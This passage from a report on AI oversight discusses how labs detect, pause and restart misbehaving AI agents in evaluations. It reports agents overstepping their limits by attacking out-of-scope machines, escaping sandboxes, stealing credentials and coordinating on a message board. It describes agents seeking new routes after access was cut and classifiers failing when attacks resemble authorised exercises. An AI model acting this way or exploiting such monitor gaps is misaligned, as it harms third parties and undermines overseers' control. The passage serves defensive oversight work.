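| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally gave up the attack but kept looking around |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Anthropic suggests that the last figure is so low because the research model's session looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the classifier has instructions not to block the intended activity of such exercises. The model used the same sort of commands it would have used on its assigned target, but on strangers' machines. The prompt hadn't stated which machines were in scope, so the classifier had no list to check them against. Stating the scope might have raised the figure considerably, but Anthropic hasn't tested this.

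A stricter filter has the opposite weakness, in that it can block legitimate work. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens, while the model was still reading the instructions. They would have blocked a session in which the model stayed in scope just as early. Anthropic uses neither system in its security tests because both raise too many flags there.

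Even a lenient reviewer is more useful if the system counts its refusals. Auto mode halts an agent after twenty refusals in a session. At a refusal rate of 7%, evenly spread, an agent would reach that limit after about 290 actions, and the research model took more than 1,300. The halt might well have come while the model was still working on its authorised target, which would have prevented the harm even if the classifier never recognised the attack.

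Anthropic has since built a stricter system for its own tests. When a new classifier detects an agent trying to escape its environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic reports that the new monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, though it built them after studying those incidents.

### Narrowing access

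An overseer who distrusts an agent's use of one resource can remove access to it and let the work continue. In the failing build example, the overseer can limit the agent's account to the project's folder. If the build needs the protected server, the overseer can supply that server's password without giving the agent the file that also contains eleven others.

Software can apply such limits quickly. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi connected a decoy to a system that withdrew access from whoever touched it. A simulated attacker with a valid key tried to log in to the decoy, and the service refused its next request for records within about 0.3 seconds. Another user's 100 requests all went through. This was a single measurement in a small laboratory, but it shows that an automatic response can cut off one user without disrupting another. In the experiments with AI models, the system withdrew access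 for only 15 minutes at a time. A short cutoff suits a warning sign that is sometimes wrong, because a harmless agent regains access when the cutoff ends.

The drawback of narrowing access is that a persistent agent can look for another route. OpenAI withdrew the shared login and blocked the known weaknesses on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July its agents had reached the internet in a different way. Similarly, when Anthropic reran its research model and showed it unmistakable evidence that its targets were real, the model never attacked them but always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. Overseers should therefore keep watching an agent after narrowing its access. If it accepts the limit and reports that it is stuck, that is some evidence of harmless intentions. An agent that tries other routes needs a stronger response, even though it may only be over-eager.

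### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI announced a new rule for its most severe alerts, such as those about the violation of a critical security boundary. These alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same procedure. People still do the pausing, but OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims to fully automate shutdown for severe problems.

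When responders traced the port sweep to ExploitGym on 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, a responder who is still unsure after half an hour has to pause the run, and anyone who wants it to continue has to show that the alarm is false. Comparing the expected harm of pausing with that of continuing favours a pause even when an attack is unlikely. The rule also means that a tired responder doesn't have to defend a pause that may turn out to have been unnecessary.

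On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the first alert. If the alert had immediately paged someone who paused the runs half an hour later, the agents would have had about five fewer hours to operate.

Whether the June alert was a false positive depends on how the term is defined. The alert was accurate, since a port sweep had taken place, and the responders knew which test had caused the sweep. Someone could call such an alert false because the activity has an explanation. Under a stricter definition, it would be false only if the explanation covered everything the responders had found, including the message board, and the activity was in scope. OpenAI hasn't published a definition that settles this.

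The rule also applies only to alerts the system has already rated severe. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which includes attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. The coordination item would have covered the message board in June.

An agent can do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's stolen credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining them. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for notifying staff, so an hour could pass between the behaviour and the pause. Overseers could instead pause the agent at once and resume it when somebody has shown that the alarm is false. If 19 out of 20 alarms are false and each takes half an hour to check, this would cause nine and a half hours of needless pauses for every real problem. That seems acceptable for an evaluation that can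 wait. It may not be for an agent that runs a hospital's booking system, where the overseer would do better to block the risky actions and leave the rest running.

### When to stop similar runs

Pausing one agent may achieve little if others have the same problem. Wijk and colleagues found about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, using one message board. One of them discovered the way into Hugging Face and posted its findings. If OpenAI had stopped that agent just afterwards, the rest could have carried on without it.

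Which agents count as "similar" depends on the explanation for the behavior. If the task is broken, the overseer should stop the other runs of that task, whichever model they use. If somebody has planted instructions in a document, the agents that have read it are at risk. If the model has a purpose of its own, every copy is suspect, including copies doing unrelated work. An overseer who can't yet choose between these explanations can briefly pause all three groups and release each one once the evidence rules out the corresponding explanation. In the case of the failing build, checking whether other agents have opened the same package documentation might take ten minutes, and most of them could then resume work.

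Stopping a group of agents takes preparation, because responders need a list of which agents belong to it. OpenAI is building tools that will let responders halt evaluations by type of work, type of agent or task. UK AISI, which had far fewer runs to deal with, ended all the related evaluations, isolated the machines and switched off its own staff's access to the most capable models within an hour of its alert. It did this before it knew whether any other run had misbehaved. The shutdown turned out to be justified, since agents had overstepped in ten runs and later agents had been reusing accounts that an earlier one left behind.

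The broadest stops are expensive. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI refers to "significant cost and delays". Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some closed pending manual review after the rest had resumed. Both companies were responding to proven break-ins. Stops of this size would be hard to justify based on one ambiguous alert.

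### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

A rule about pausing is of little use if the person who sees the alert has no authority to pause. OpenAI is specifying who decides whether to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, notify outsiders and approve a restart in a misalignment incident. It hasn't published which roles hold these powers, but paged responders can end an experiment themselves.

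It makes sense to let anyone on call pause a run alone, because a mistaken pause wastes some time and a colleague can reverse it within minutes. Restarting a run by mistake may release an agent that has already learned how to get out, so it makes sense to require a second, more senior person for a restart. Ideally, that person wouldn't be responsible for the run's deadline, since OpenAI's executives reportedly answered worries about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule.

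Before approving a restart, this person should ask what has changed. On 7 July, OpenAI's evaluations resumed on repaired infrastructure with the same models and the same sort of tasks. It would be useful to require that somebody has found a cause, removed or blocked it, and checked other runs for the same behaviour. For the failing build, this could be as simple as naming the permitted server in the request and checking the week's other builds for logins from the same file.

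Anthropic applied a demanding version of this to its training environments in April, before any of these incidents came to light. It froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. The freeze didn't catch every problem, but flagged environments stayed out of training until somebody had fixed them and they had passed a new review.

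OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. OpenAI released it with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Regular disclosure could help other overseers learn which early signs matter, since they rarely see enough incidents of their own to tell.

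### Needless stops and alert fatigue

Every needless stop makes the next alarm a little less credible, as Israel's costly mobilisation did in the spring of 1973. The 30-minute rule may add to the problem, because a responder who has to choose between pausing an important run and declaring an alert false has a reason to declare it false, and the temptation grows with each false alarm.

People are poor at reviewing long series of mostly harmless requests. Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had given earlier. Most of those requests probably deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence is that Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands over whole sessions, while auto mode caught 89%. The company made auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans.

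Handing routine approvals to a classifier leaves people with only the decisions that need judgement. This works only if the classifier's mistakes differ from the agent's. A classifier that fails to recognise an attack presented as an exercise will keep making the same mistake, whereas a human reviewer might ask a colleague. Overseers can check for this by having people read a random sample of the classifier's approvals.

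Overseers should also check dismissed alerts. After Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed flags on flawed training environments as false positives, it began tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An overseer can go further and require a written reason for every dismissed severe alert, filed where the next person on call will see it. If the team that saw the message board in May had left such a note, the responders on 27 June could have learned that this was the second time.
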